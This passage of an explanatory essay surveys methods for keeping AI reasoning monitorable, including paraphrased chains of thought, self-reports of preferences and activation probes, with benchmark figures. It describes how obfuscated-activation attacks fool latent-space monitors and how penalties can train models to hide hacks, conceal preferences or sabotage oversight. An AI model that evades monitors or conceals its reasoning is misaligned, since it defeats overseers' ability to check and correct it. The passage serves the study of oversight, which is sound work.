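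This method addresses unreadable steps, and the sneaky prover gives it some protection against solutions that merely look convincing. But it only checks that the solution is valid, so a model that can get the answer, 1692, without partial products can still write them out correctly. In Kaufmann and his colleagues' terms, a reward for sound steps is aligned with the reward for the answer, but it doesn't make the model use those steps.

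*on keeping chains of thought monitorable* mentions a less demanding way to preserve plain language: paraphrasing the model's chain during training before the model reads it back. If "watchers" comes back as "observers", the model can't rely on a private meaning it has attached to "watchers". But paraphrasing wouldn't address idle steps, and it could damage reasoning that depends on exact wording, as mathematics and code often do.

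To get models to write down steps they would otherwise leave unwritten, Karthik, Liza and Mariia propose in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* teaching a model to stop its forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. With fewer layers to work in, the model would have less room for silent calculation and would have to write more down. This is only a proposal so far. It goes against the trend toward deeper silent computation, and it would make the text longer.

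### Teaching a model to report its own preferences

Adam Morris, who led the study of people choosing homes and films, also helped run a similar experiment on language models. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights. When choosing between apartments, for example, a model might learn to give natural light a large weight and quiet a very small one. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights.

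The researchers afterwards asked each model how much weight it gave to each attribute. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights its choices revealed. The researchers then trained the models on correct answers for some kinds of choice and tested them on others. The correlation rose to about 0.75, close to what people had managed with homes. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences the researchers hadn't given them.

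The models wrote no reasoning before they chose, so this method offers a way to learn about unwritten steps. There is also more reason to trust its results than those of the other methods, because the researchers compared each report with the model's actual behavior. The main drawback is that checking a report requires someone to install the weights or estimate them from many choices, as Slovic did with his stockbrokers. A list of weights also doesn't explain a long calculation. And the experiment gave the models no reason to lie, so a model that had learned to conceal a preference might still describe its taste in apartments accurately.

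### Reading activations instead of words

All of these methods rely on what a model writes. An *activation monitor* instead reads the numbers inside the network, using the kind of probe that can predict an answer before the reasoning ends. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The model doesn't have to change, so it loses no accuracy and writes no extra text. In principle, the monitor can detect a plan even if the steps are unwritten, idle or unreadable.

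Anwar and colleagues compared such a probe with two monitors that read text. The task was to predict from part of a chain whether a small reasoning model would respond safely to a harmful request. These are the results on one of their three benchmarks, HarmBench, where guessing would score 50%:

| | Before the mutual-information training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First text monitor | 60.5% | 70.2% |
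| Second text monitor | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| Activation probe | 71.4% | 80.2% |

The probe was also ahead on the other two benchmarks. But its results still depended on the text, because it read the network's activity at the last token of the partial chain, and everything the model has written so far affects that activity. This may be why training the chain to be more informative also helped the probe.

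A probe can find only what it has been trained to find with labeled examples, and real examples are scarce for the behavior that worries overseers most, such as a model sabotaging its own oversight. A person reading a chain of thought, by contrast, can notice a plan that nobody anticipated. A probe also returns only a number, so an investigator who wants to know why the number is high has to go back to the text or do much slower work on the network. The number may also mean less than it seems to, as with the carries that probes could detect in Dalton's study of addition.

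Activations can mislead a monitor too. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Luke Bailey, Alex Serrano and colleagues searched for inputs that would make a model comply with harmful requests while its internal activity looked harmless. Against some probes, their attacks cut the share of harmful responses detected from 100% to zero and still got the model to comply about 90% of the time. Developers who penalize a model whenever a probe flags it risk training it to disguise its activations, much as penalizing it for admitting a hack trains it to stop admitting hacks. However, when the task was to write database queries, the model's work got worse as its activations became harder to read.
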